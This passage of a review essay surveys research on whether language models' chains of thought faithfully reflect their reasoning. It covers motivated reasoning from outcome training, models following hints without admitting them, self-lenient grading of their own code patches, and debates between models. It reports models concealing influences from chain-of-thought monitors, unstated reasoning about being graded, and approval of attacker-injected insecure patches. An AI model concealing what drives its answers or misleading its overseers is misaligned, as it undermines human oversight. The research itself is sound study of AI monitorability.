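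These results match the toy example fairly well. Where the model could learn a puzzle without a chain, the reward did not push it to write a useful one, and its chains mostly stayed as they were. Puzzles whose chains scored low before training tended to score low afterwards, with a correlation of .40 for importance and .62 for sufficiency. The chains reliably improved on both measures only where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points. In geometry, for example, the model learned to write out slopes and equations that another model could check. On puzzles about rearranging a grid of numbers, it became more accurate, but its chains shrank to vague plans. These were small models on short puzzles, and a much larger model on long problems might depend more on its chain, as R1 did on GPQA-Diamond.

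Two other papers, using different measures, report that outcome rewards did not improve the chain. *FaithRL* (2026) found no meaningful increase in the share of "faithful" steps under standard training, but it judged faithfulness by comparing steps with a reference solution. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) reports that in models that process images and text, the share of responses whose chain was both correct and consistent with the answer often fell during training. Neither result shows what the models relied on, because a chain can match a reference solution and still play no part in producing the answer.

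Yu and colleagues also found two ways to improve the chains. The first was to show the model a few worked solutions from a stronger model before outcome training. On eight puzzles where the chain had made almost no difference, 64 such solutions raised the final importance score from about 0.05 to 0.4 and also raised accuracy. The second was to add importance or sufficiency to the reward, which improved both without reducing accuracy.

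When sufficiency is rewarded, the grade again depends on the chain, so training could favour text that only satisfies the grader. Yu and colleagues worried that the model would raise its score by copying the question into its chain, but the improvement remained under a stricter measure that deletes such copies. The team working on image models rewarded the model only when its answer was correct and its chain consistently supported that answer, but the model learned to rely on shortcuts.

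## Models that argue for what they were trained to do

Developers may use an outcome reward to train a model to prefer one kind of answer and later instruct it to give the opposite kind. If the model still gives the kind it was trained to prefer, its chain of thought has to get from the instructions to an answer that goes against them. Some researchers call this motivated reasoning, a term from psychology. Others use the term when a model adopts an answer suggested in the prompt and defends it without mentioning the suggestion.

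### Strained arguments and missing causes

A hypothetical choice can illustrate both uses. A user asks whether to take £500 now or £800 in a year, and the model has been instructed to put long-term benefit first. Training has biased the model toward immediate rewards, so it writes that having money now is good for long-term peace of mind and recommends the £500. The argument is strained, but the chain of thought may well include everything that led to the answer. Now suppose that the model doesn't have this bias and would have recommended the £800, but the prompt includes a statement that an expert would take the £500. The model recommends the £500 and gives a reasonable argument about inflation, but it doesn't mention the expert's choice, which changed its answer.

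Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, start from Kunda's account of motivated reasoning, in which people build a case for a conclusion they already want. They apply the term to models that do the same for a conclusion their training led them to prefer. They treat faithfulness separately, since a chain of thought can faithfully record distorted reasoning, and a careful argument can be unfaithful because the model reached its answer some other way. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, use the term when a model given a hint would have answered differently without it.

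Neither property is the same as being post-hoc. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) points out that reasoning a model writes after reaching its conclusion can still be faithful.

Researchers can show that a chain of thought is unfaithful by finding something that changed the answer and checking whether the chain mentions it. But to show that its argument is slanted towards a trained preference, they have to judge how good the argument is.

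### Training one way and instructing the other

Howe and Carroll trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta, on questions with two options each. In one set of 288 questions, a safe option guaranteed a middling result, while a risky one might turn out better or worse. The other set had 299 questions, which offered a reward now or a larger reward later. They trained a separate model for each of the four preferences, which were for the risky option, the safe option, the immediate reward, and the later reward.

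In each round of training, each model wrote 16 responses to every question, with its reasoning and its answer in separate marked sections. A program gave a response 1 point if it recommended the favoured option and 0 if it didn't, with a small penalty for the wrong format, but did not score the reasoning. For each question, the researchers then adjusted the model to make responses like the highest-scoring one more likely and responses like the lowest-scoring one less likely. By the end of the ten rounds, the models usually earned the highest possible score.

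Howe and Carroll tested the models on about 60 unseen questions, adding a list of written principles that opposed their training. For example, the model trained to favour immediate rewards received principles that favoured long-term benefit. The models followed such principles less and less as training went on. In one response, the model chose the immediate reward, misread a principle about being helpful as support for that choice, and played down a principle about creating value. It wrote of the later reward, "I may not even need it in a year." Models trained in opposite directions showed the same pattern, so the result cannot come from a preference for risk or quick rewards that Llama already had.

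Howe and Carroll had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a more capable model from Google, score the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). They gave it the principles, the question and the chain, along with a list of signs to look for, such as logical jumps and vague statements. The scores rose steadily over the ten rounds.

To check the judge, one of the authors scored 50 responses from the eighth round of the model trained to favour immediate rewards. The author and the judge gave the same score in 27 cases and differed by one point in 19. They differed by two points in three cases, and in the last one of them gave a 1 and the other a 5. Howe and Carroll also calculated Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance,

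κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of cases on which two raters agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If two raters agree on 90% of cases when chance alone would produce 50%, κ is 0.8. Howe and Carroll found a κ of 0.80 when they counted scores of 1 and 2 as genuine and the rest as motivated, and 0.86 when they counted the 3s as genuine too.

The agreement is good, but it only shows that the author and the judge saw the same faults in the text. Logical jumps and vague statements could also appear because ten rounds of narrow training had made a small model worse at applying any principles. The fall in fully genuine reasoning also closely tracked the fall in answers that followed the principles, so the judge may have marked some chains down for their conclusions. Testing the same models on principles unrelated to the trained preference would help. If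 they reasoned about those as well as before training, poor ability could not explain the scores.

The prompt in the main experiment also invited the model to justify itself, because it asked first for the response the model thought correct and then for a review of each principle. Howe and Carroll reply that the model could have given a first answer that fitted the principles, since they were in its prompt from the start and it generates everything in one response. But once a model has given an answer, the rest of its text must either defend or contradict it, and Tetlock's participants who had already taken a position mostly defended it. Howe and Carroll therefore also tried a prompt that told the model to follow the principles rigorously. The models complied more often with this prompt, but in most settings compliance still fell over the ten rounds and motivated reasoning still rose, though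 less smoothly.

Their evidence comes from one small model, and they ran each experiment once, without error bars. Their training data consisted entirely of preferences that the later principles opposed, which they doubt any leading developer would use. They do not know what would happen if such examples made up only 5% of the data. They note that a model doesn't need a chain of thought to answer questions like these, and ask whether harder tasks would leave less room for motivated reasoning. They also cite related evidence from James Chua and colleagues, who used a different method. They trained models on written examples of harmful answers, and the models' chains of thought afterwards played down the dangers.

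If the effect is real, an outcome reward could produce it without anyone rewarding persuasive reasons, because such a reward reinforces any chain that ends in the favoured option. The models thus practised reasoning that always ended in that option. When Howe and Carroll then gave them principles that supported a different choice, their chains mentioned the principles but still ended in the option favoured in training.

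### Following a hint without mentioning it

Mirtaheri and Belkin identified motivated reasoning from the models' answers, not from the quality of the text. They gave three small models, Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B, multiple-choice questions about general knowledge, science, algebra and common sense. Each model first answered a question without a hint, then answered it again once for each option, with a hint at that option. They sorted the responses by comparing each hinted answer with the original one.

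| Category | Answer to the plain question | Answer with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated | Another option | The hinted option |
| Resistant | Another option | The same as before |
| Aligned | The hinted option | The hinted option |

There were three types of hint. A sycophancy hint was a statement that an expert favoured an option. A metadata hint was a label in tags around the question that marked an option as correct. A consistency hint was an inserted earlier reply in which the model appeared to have already chosen an option, followed by a request to explain its reasoning before giving a final answer.

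Consistency hints changed the most answers and metadata hints the fewest. This may be partly because asking a model to explain an answer is already asking it to justify that answer. The set-up resembles the choice blindness experiments, in which people explained choices they had never made. Hints changed the models' answers least often on algebra problems, where the models could calculate the answer, and more often on common-sense questions.

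A model that follows a hint isn't necessarily making a mistake. If it is unsure of the answer, an expert's opinion is evidence, and a person would be right to give it some weight. The fault is in presenting other reasons as the ones that decided its answer. In Howe and Carroll's experiment, the fault is in the answer itself, which goes against the instructions, and the model might conceal nothing in its chain of thought.

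### Predicting the outcome before any text

Mirtaheri and Belkin suspected that a model might settle on the hinted option as soon as it had processed the prompt, then write a justification. If so, its activations should show this before it writes anything. They trained probes on the activations at the end of the prompt to predict whether the response would be motivated. For the expert and metadata hints, they excluded every chain containing the word "hint", "expert" or "metadata", so the probes had to work on chains that did not openly mention the hint.

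The probes had AUCs between 65% and 82%, depending on the model, the questions and the hint. AUC is the probability that a probe rates a randomly chosen motivated case above a randomly chosen case of another kind, so guessing gives 50%. Much of what determines whether a model will follow a hint is therefore already present when it starts to write.

A probe could do fairly well just by detecting how uncertain the model is, since an uncertain model is easier to sway, so its success doesn't have to mean that the model has already chosen its answer. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) makes this plausible. It reports that models gave unfaithful explanations more often on questions where their initial belief was weak, and that when their belief was strong, they usually gave the same answer with or without a chain of thought. Chains of thought that make no difference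 to the answer may therefore tend to occur on different questions from those that hide an influence.

Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained probes to recover which option the hint had pointed to. Their clearest example is Qwen answering general-knowledge questions with an expert's hint, where chance accuracy is 25%. In one middle layer of the network, the probe's accuracy was 99% at the start of the chain, fell almost to chance partway through, and rose to 95% near the end. They interpret this as the model returning to the hint as it approaches its final answer, though the chain never refers to it.

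The hint may still matter at the low point in the middle, because it stays in the prompt and the model can draw on it again at any step. At the high point at the end, a probe could succeed by detecting the answer the model is about to give, since that answer is the hinted option when the model follows the hint. But Mirtaheri and Belkin found that probes at the end of the chain also recovered the hint well when the model had not followed it. These probes were right more than 86% of the time in every setting in Qwen and Gemma, and less often in Llama.

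None of this shows that the activations the probes rely on cause the model to follow the hint. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave that question to future work, and they caution that their results may not extend beyond multiple-choice questions with an explicit hint. Like Howe and Carroll, they found that the reasoning text could mislead a language model acting as overseer.

### Which hints models admit to

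Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, measured how often a model's chain of thought describes the influence of a cue that the model followed. They added cues to general-knowledge questions, picked out the cases where the model switched to the suggested answer, and had another model check the chains. A chain that only repeated the cue did not count. When the cue was a Stanford professor's opinion, DeepSeek-R1 described its influence in 59% of these cases, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's ordinary chat model.

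Reasoning models acknowledged the influence of most cues more often than ordinary models did, but not all. When the user replied to an answer with "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?", every model almost always failed to acknowledge why it changed its answer. When the researchers inserted a wrong answer as if the model had given it and asked for a second look, R1 described the influence in 6% of cases and Google's reasoning model in none.

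Chua and Evans suggest that approval-based training taught ordinary models not to mention cues. A grader who doesn't know that the model switched its answer may mistake an honest remark about a cue for confusion or invention. As an indirect test, they had GPT-4o grade pairs of responses to the same question, and it strongly preferred the ones that omitted the cue. In one example it gave 9 to a response that asserted the professor's answer and 0 to one that admitted deferring to the professor. GPT-4o was only a stand-in for the graders that developers use, but its preference fits the argument that R1's training gave it less incentive to leave out its hesitations, because it mostly rewarded correct answers.

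Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a similar test on 12 reasoning models with public weights, using 498 questions. He added six kinds of hint, all pointing to a wrong option, and found 10,276 cases in which a written hint had changed the answer. Claude Sonnet 4, the main judge, classified the chain as openly relying on the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was only weakly related to model size. A second check accepted any chain containing words that suggested a hint, such as "professor", and had three other models vote on the rest.

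| What the hint claimed | Main judge | Second check |
|---|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believed it | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata listed it as correct | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expected it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone had taken it from the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two columns differ most for the professor. Nearly every chain mentioned him, but the main judge classified only about half as depending on his opinion. The result changes by more than 40 points depending on whether honesty is defined to include chains that cite the professor and then argue from the subject itself.

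The choice of judge and the wording of the hints probably explain much of the disagreement between studies. Young reports that Yanda Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that R1 acknowledged hints 39% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25%, whereas he measured 74.8% for R1. He attributes the gap to his more explicit hints, a more generous judge and possible updates to the model. A single percentage for a model's faithfulness therefore means little without details of the test, and comparisons within one study are safer. In both Young's data and Chua and Evans's, models acknowledged being influenced by an answer presented as their own less often than by most other hints.

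Young also searched for the tell-tale words in the final answers, which are what users would read. On average, about 87.5% of the chains contained them, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its chains and in none of its final answers. Young interprets this as models suppressing what they had recognized, but final answers may also omit the hint because they are short and leave out most of what the chain contains. Either way, users who read only the final answer usually see a justification that doesn't mention the hint.

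### The same answer to opposite questions

Hints are artificial, and a model might treat them differently from influences in ordinary use. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, avoided hints by asking questions in reversed pairs, such as whether film A came out later than film B and whether film B came out later than film A. A model that answers "no" to both contradicts itself.

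When asked whether a river in India lies south of a salt flat in Argentina, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned correctly that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and answered "no". When asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it usually answered "no" again, this time arguing that places on different continents are not south of one another in any meaningful sense.

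The researchers put 4,834 such pairs to 15 models and collected ten answers to each question. They flagged a pair if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model leaned towards "yes" or "no" on that type of question overall, and the right answer to the question it did worse on went against that leaning.

| Model | Flagged pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
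| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, short reasoning | 0.04% |

Arcuschin and colleagues think that the flagged models lean towards one answer and construct reasons for it. They found signs of this leaning in the activations before the reasoning began, as Mirtaheri and Belkin later did with hints. But they also consider that the wording of a question might affect which facts the model recalls, which could lead it to different answers without any prior leaning. In about half of its flagged pairs, a typical model changed its facts but not its line of argument, for instance by giving the same film two release dates. In others it changed both. In 18% it changed only the argument, as with the river, and differences in recall cannot explain those.

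The lowest rates should not carry much weight. Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that about 2% of their pairs are still ambiguous, so the same answer to both could be defensible. That is more than the share flagged for the best models, but far too little to explain GPT-4o-mini's 13%. Claude's 0.04% is also low partly because it often declined to answer when given a short reasoning allowance. With a much longer allowance, it declined less often and sometimes made up reasons for an answer.

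They also looked at competition mathematics solutions that reached the right final answer. One problem asks for which powers *n* the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, answering without its extended reasoning, tried a single example for *n* = 2, which failed. It then claimed that "careful examination" had ruled out every power above 1. The conclusion was right, but the text contains no such examination. Models trained to reason took such shortcuts less often than ordinary ones from the same developers.

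### What developers report about current models

The models in these experiments are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and the chains of stronger models look better on hard problems. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind scored chains on legibility (whether a person can follow them) and coverage (whether they contain all the reasoning a person would need to produce the answer). Several leading models scored highly on difficult benchmarks. Coverage resembles the sufficiency that Yu and colleagues measured and has the same limit, because a chain can contain enough to justify an answer and still omit what made the model choose it.

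For the newest models, the main evidence comes from the companies that sell them. In its May 2026 system card (the safety report published with a model) for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic called the model's stated reasoning a good reflection of what it went on to do. A month later, in the card for its stronger model Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that both models reason about being graded at significant rates and do not always put this into words. These statements are compatible because a chain of thought can be a good guide to the model's next action and still leave out something that shaped it, such as a hint. Anthropic also found Mythos 5's reasoning text somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models.

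OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a similar change in GPT-6 Astra, released in September. The model's chain of thought is less informative than its predecessor's, even though it behaved better in OpenAI's alignment tests.

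## Language models checking their own answers and each other's

People find flaws in an argument more readily when they think somebody else made it. Whether language models do the same matters because developers often have a model check its own work, such as code changes it has just written.

### One mistake in two places

A chat model reads a conversation as a series of turns, each labelled as the user's or its own, so an experimenter can put the same mistake under either label and compare the model's responses. Tsui (2025) did this in *Self-Correction Bench* with trivial questions, school mathematics and harder mathematics. In the simplest example, the model explained that 1 + 1 is 2 when the user's message claimed it was 3, but simply ended its reply when the same claim appeared in its own turn.

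Tsui measures the difference as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own mistake) / (accuracy after the user's mistake).

A model's blind spot is the percentage drop in how often it reaches the right answer when a mistake is its own rather than the user's. For example, a drop from 80% to 20% is a blind spot of 75%. The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 open models not trained to reason, and Claude Sonnet 4's was 41.4%. A lack of knowledge cannot explain the gap, because each model faced the same mistake in both conditions.

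The result looks like selective laziness in people, but the tests differ. Nobody asks the model to check its own turn, whereas it is expected to reply to a user's message. Tsui accepts that the design cannot separate the effect of who wrote the text from the effect of whose turn it is in. The models also had not made these mistakes themselves. When Tsui showed models mistakes they had made and left uncorrected, presented as someone else's, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. In a similar test by Trouche and colleagues, people rejected about two thirds of their own invalid arguments. Most of the mistakes a model leaves uncorrected therefore seem to be ones it would miss in anyone's work, though Tsui regards the models' detection rates as a minimum.

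Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Tsui thinks the blind spot comes from the examples used in training. Most ordinary collections of examples contain almost no words that signal a change of course, such as "wait" or "however", because people write down finished answers and leave out their false starts. In two large collections written by reasoning models, the median example had 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Training a small Llama model on 5,306 examples of this kind cut its blind spot by 76%, even on mathematics, which made up under 2% of the examples.

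Reasoning models had a small or negative blind spot. The table shows how often each model answered correctly after a mistake in its own turn.

| Model | Without reasoning | Without reasoning, "Wait" added | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (V3, then R1) | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
| phi-4 | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32.8% | 85.6% | 87.6% |

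One exception is a small Llama model that DeepSeek trained on R1's chains of thought. On trivial questions, it recovered from 91% of the mistakes when they were the user's but only 46% when they were its own.

### Grading finished work

A model that corrects itself while solving a problem may still grade its finished work leniently. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models write software patches and then rate how correct or risky the patches were. Each model rated its patch in the same response, in the next turn when the user asked, or, as a baseline, in a new conversation where the patch appeared in the user's message.

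Models rated the same work as more correct and less risky when it appeared in their own turn. The bias was larger for bad work than for good work, so the ratings became worse at telling the two apart. In one comparison, the probability that a working patch got a higher rating than a broken one was 0.99 when the model rated them in a new conversation, 0.92 in the next turn and 0.89 in the same response. In another, models were five times as likely to approve a patch with a security hole, introduced through an attacker's hidden instructions, when the patch appeared in their own turn. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, and 0 when it had just leaked the document itself. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason made no consistent difference.

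Telling a model that it had written the patch made little difference, as average ratings usually stayed within half a point whoever the prompt named as the author. By contrast, a false label was enough to make people reject their own arguments. In the coding tests, the bias also mostly vanished when another model's patch was placed in the judging model's turn, so the position of the text is not enough alone to cause the bias. Familiar style is not enough alone either, since the model saw the same text in the baseline. Khullar and colleagues suggest that the model somehow recognizes its own answer, and that having produced it works like a commitment.

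Their coding results seem to conflict with Tsui's, since Tsui's models overlooked mistakes they had not made. This is probably because Khullar and colleagues asked for a judgment every time, and Tsui did not. Much of Tsui's blind spot would then come from models not checking at all, which would explain why one word could remove most of it. Khullar and colleagues found a bias that remains even when the model checks. Developers can mostly avoid this bias by moving the work to a new conversation, though the tests were short and simple compared with what coding programs do over many hours.

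Starting a new conversation doesn't remove a model's bias towards its own kind of writing. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compared models that judge answers in several languages with human judges. For most pairs of a judge and a related model, the judge favoured the related model's answers more than humans did, even after the researchers subtracted the corresponding excess in six unrelated judges. Researchers cited by Khullar and colleagues trace this self-preference partly to familiarity, because a model gives higher scores to text that it finds predictable, including its own. The preference therefore need not involve lenience towards a known author.

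### Noticing a mistake and repairing it

The pessimistic view of self-correction comes from a study that predates reasoning models. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked a model a question, told it to review its answer and report problems, and then asked the question again. On school mathematics problems, the reviews made every model less accurate.

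| Model | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | Reviews only of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-4 | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% | not tested |
| Llama 2 70B | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% | not tested |

For the last column, the researchers used the answer key to stop the process as soon as the model gave the right answer. Earlier reports of successful self-correction relied on this kind of help.

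Some arithmetic shows what the key contributed. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right, *d* the share of wrong answers the model notices, *r* the share of those it repairs, and *f* the share of right answers it spoils. After a review,

accuracy = a + (1 − a)dr − af.

If a model starts at 95% accuracy, notices 60% of its mistakes, repairs half of those and spoils 5% of its right answers, it gains 1.5 points and loses 4.75, because it has many more right answers to spoil than mistakes to repair. With the answer key, it notices every mistake (*d* = 1) and spoils no right answers (*f* = 0), so only its repair rate, *r*, limits the result. By this measure, GPT-3.5 repaired 35% of its mistakes within two attempts, and GPT-4 repaired 44%. Reviews did harm because the models could not tell right answers from wrong ones, and even the answer key did not bring them to 100% because they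 were weak at repair. Tyen and colleagues reported the same division between finding mistakes and repairing them in their 2024 paper, *LLMs Cannot Find Reasoning Errors, but Can Correct Them given the Error Location*.

Some reported gains and losses from review may come from changes in an answer's format rather than from reasoning. A grading program marks an answer wrong if it cannot read it, and a review can make an unreadable answer readable, or the reverse. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) separated these format changes from real changes of answer in small and medium-sized models, and found that format accounted for nearly all the swing between apparent improvement and apparent harm.

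Reasoning models learn to correct themselves partway through a chain of thought. Tsui argues that outcome rewards help because they do not penalize mistakes the model recovers from, whereas people who write or choose training examples prefer polished answers. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) teaches a model to prefer correct steps before teaching it to flag and replace wrong ones, on the grounds that errors in judging a step and errors in rewriting it compound when a model learns both at once.

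The written chain is an unreliable guide to either skill. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), researchers inserted mistakes into chains of thought for school mathematics problems. DeepSeek's R1 models still gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases without correcting the mistake in the chain, and openly corrected it in fewer than 6%. Someone reading only the chains would think the R1 models had missed nearly all the mistakes. Qwen3-4B openly corrected the mistake in 42.7% of cases, and in 81.9% on a second set of mathematics problems. Chains can also overstate how much checking is going on, since models go on writing "wait" after their answer has settled.

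### Arguing for every answer

A prompt can ask a model to make a case for each possible answer instead of criticizing the one it gave. Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy (2024), in *Let's Argue Both Sides*, cite Mercier and Sperber and reason that models trained on human conversation may have picked up a skill for argument that ordinary prompts leave unused. One version of their prompt has the model argue for and against each option, rank the arguments, and give the answer with the strongest case. The other has it state what would have to be true for each option to be right and rank those assumptions by plausibility.

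They tested nine models on nine sets of questions, 81 combinations in all. Their method beat a request for a chain of thought in 47 of them, and beat both that and a plain question in 38. The breakdown implies that a win by either version of the method counted, which makes these totals less impressive than they look. If all the prompts were equally good, the better of the two versions would beat the chain-of-thought request by luck in two thirds of the combinations, or 54, and would beat both that and the plain question in half, or about 40.

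Most of the benefit came from a few cases. On a test of judging argument quality, the small model Gemma 2B scored 80.9% when it used arguments for and against, up from 59.5% when it was simply asked the question. But on common-sense questions, Llama 3 8B fell from 71.4% with an ordinary chain of thought to 64.1%. Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy suspect that a capable model that already knows the answer can abandon it after writing a good argument for a wrong one. Because the same model writes and judges all the arguments, it will still choose wrongly if it cannot tell a sound argument from a merely plausible one.

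### Debates between copies of one model

In a debate, several models answer a question, read one another's answers and reasons, and answer again. Debate should be compared with self-consistency, a less compute-intensive method that samples many answers from one model and takes the most common. Huang and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 debate school mathematics problems for two rounds, which takes nine responses per problem. The debate scored 83.0%, against 76.7% for a single answer. Self-consistency with nine answers scored 88.2%.

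If nine answers were each right 76.7% of the time, independently, a majority would be right about 96% of the time. The actual vote was right much less often because a model tends to fail on the same questions each time. These shared failures also limit what copies of a model can learn from one another, since they often lack the same piece of the solution.

*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports that newer small models do no better. It compared teams of identical models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, with single models that reviewed their own answers. Debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as much text and was equally or less accurate. In the worst configurations, models adopted the majority's answer 85.5% of the time and abandoned 70% of previously correct answers after seeing the others' reasons. In those configurations, the final vote also lost 32.3 percentage points of accuracy by missing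 right answers that somebody on the team had given. Conformity was already high when a model saw only two others. In human groups working on problems with a provable answer, by contrast, one person who understands the solution can often persuade the rest.

Models sometimes change their answers without conforming to others. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) asked five copies of GPT-4o 4,900 exam questions and kept 1,040 on which they disagreed. Each copy then reconsidered its answer alone, after seeing only the others' answers, and after seeing their reasoning too. When the copies reconsidered alone, their answers were stable in only 3,277 of the 5,200 cases. Attributing every change to the group would exaggerate its influence, so the study measures strict conformity only among the stable cases.

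Language models seem to change their answers too easily when contradicted. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Google's Gemma 3 12B which of two figures was a city's latitude, then gave it advice from an invented second model with a stated accuracy. If the model is 75% sure of its answer and an adviser that is right 70% of the time disagrees, Bayes' rule lowers its odds from 3 to 3 × 0.3/0.7 ≈ 1.3, so it should be about 56% sure and keep its answer. In the experiments, opposing advice shifted models' confidence more than Bayes' rule allows and more than supporting advice did. People who estimated life expectancy, by contrast, gave advice too little weight.

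Yet the same models were reluctant to change an answer they could see. Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when its first answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. With the answer visible and no opposing advice, it never changed. This resembles people's attachment to a number labelled as theirs, and it would lead to two kinds of error in a debate between copies of a model. Copies that made the same mistake would confirm it, and a copy that was alone in being right would be likely to yield.

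### Pecher's test of the argumentative theory

Tom Pecher, a student at the University of Bath, argues that debates between language models fail because researchers ignore the argumentative theory, which relies on disagreement, and instead use identical models and ask them to cooperate. His master's dissertation of May 2026, *Social Reasoning in Machines*, sets up debates that meet the theory's conditions.

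The main experiment used 100 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions and four models, ranging from Ministral 3, with 3 billion parameters, to Mistral Large, with 675 billion. Each model answered the questions, then spent four rounds criticizing the other three models' answers and revising its own in response to their criticisms. Pecher told the critics to look for faults rather than say whether they agreed. With *n* models, *q* questions and *r* rounds, a debate takes qn + qrn² prompts, or 6,800 here. Pecher ran everything three times.

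The group's scores rose and drew closer together, but not in the control conditions. When the critics supplied irrelevant material, the small models got worse and the large ones barely changed. When each model revised its answers alone, scores stayed almost flat. Groups of four copies of the same model gained nothing at any of three sizes, which agrees with *The Cost of Consensus*. Mixing different models didn't always help either, since a group of four different small models declined over the rounds, while a group of medium-sized ones improved a little.

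Pecher also tried to create diversity by running five copies of GPT-4o-mini with different amounts of randomness in their choice of words. The copies with more randomness improved in debate, but they also improved when they tried again alone. Some of their first answers had turned into gibberish, and a second attempt was enough to fix them. He concluded that randomness is a poor substitute for differences in knowledge.

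The evidence that the debates worked for the reasons Mercier and Sperber give is weaker. To test whether models are lazy about their own arguments and vigilant about others', Pecher read the logs of ten randomly chosen questions and compared the debate with solo revision. He reports 18 more correct cases in the debate, but the figures in his table add up to 16, and two of those are first answers, given before any criticism. Mistral Large did worse in the debate than alone. Pecher also never showed a model its own argument as somebody else's, so he tested whether criticism helps but not whether models judge their own work more leniently.

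In the same sample, answers were right about 90% of the time after criticism that supported the right option, and 53% of the time after criticism that did not. Pecher takes this as a sign that valid arguments persuade the group. Easy questions would produce the same pattern, because both the critics and the model they criticize would tend to get them right.

A weak model could also gain in a mixed group just by copying a strong one. In a further experiment, eight fixed critics of various sizes questioned one model at a time, and the results give some reason to doubt that copying explains the whole gain. Over five rounds Gemma 3 4B rose from 51% to 77%, but Llama 1B, with the same critics, rose only from 10% to 23%. To benefit, a model apparently needs some ability to recognize a good argument, as the members of human groups do. This ability can fail badly. In a few debates, Qwen3 Coder gradually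 persuaded the whole group that Mistral Large was really a Qwen model.

Pecher did no significance tests and describes the results as suggestive, but he concludes that reasoning by argument is probably better for any kind of reasoner, not only for humans. The experiments cannot support this conclusion because they don't compare debate with a vote among the same four models' first answers. A vote would also draw on the models' different knowledge, and it would take 400 prompts instead of 6,800.

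## Where evolved justification and trained chains of thought differ

In *Social Reasoning in Machines*, Pecher argues that reasoning is not tied to biology, because a group of people can reason better than any of its members even though the group is not an organism. But similar behaviour in people and language models can have different causes. The comparison has to cover what natural selection or training favours, who reads the reasons, what the reasoner can lose, and whether the reasons affect the conclusion.

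### What natural selection and training favour

According to Mercier and Sperber, natural selection favoured people who could persuade a wary listener. A false conclusion with a good argument might succeed where a true one with a poor argument failed. An outcome reward, by contrast, does not depend on the quality of the argument.

Natural selection acted on listeners as well as speakers. Sperber denied that argument is mainly manipulation, on the grounds that listeners harmed by manipulation would evolve defences. A model's grader is usually a program or another model that stays the same throughout training. If it wrongly approves some wording, the model can keep earning rewards with it until a developer notices. When the grader reads the reasons, training lacks the pressure that, on the theory, keeps human arguments mostly honest.

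In *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, Hiroyuki Chuma and three co-authors argue that even an exact grader does not teach a model to check its own steps. In the mathematical proof-search systems they consider, a program checks only the finished proof, and the network that proposes the steps trains on the result. They think this improves the network's sense of where to look, which they compare to intuition.

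### Readers, stakes and effects

A person who argues usually knows whom she is addressing and can see whether she has convinced them. A model trained on an outcome reward has no reader for its chain of thought during training, but it has readers later, including users and the programs developers use to watch for misbehaviour. Boppana and colleagues describe these programs as cooperative listeners at best, and reasoning models as uncooperative speakers.

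*Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on medical calculations, then gave its chains of thought to five other models and had them answer the same questions. The trained model's own accuracy rose from 11% before training to 18% after it. The five other models agreed with one another far more often after the training (0.39, up from 0.11), but they were right no more often (29%, down from 30%). The training may have made the chains more persuasive, or the chains may just have stated an answer more plainly.

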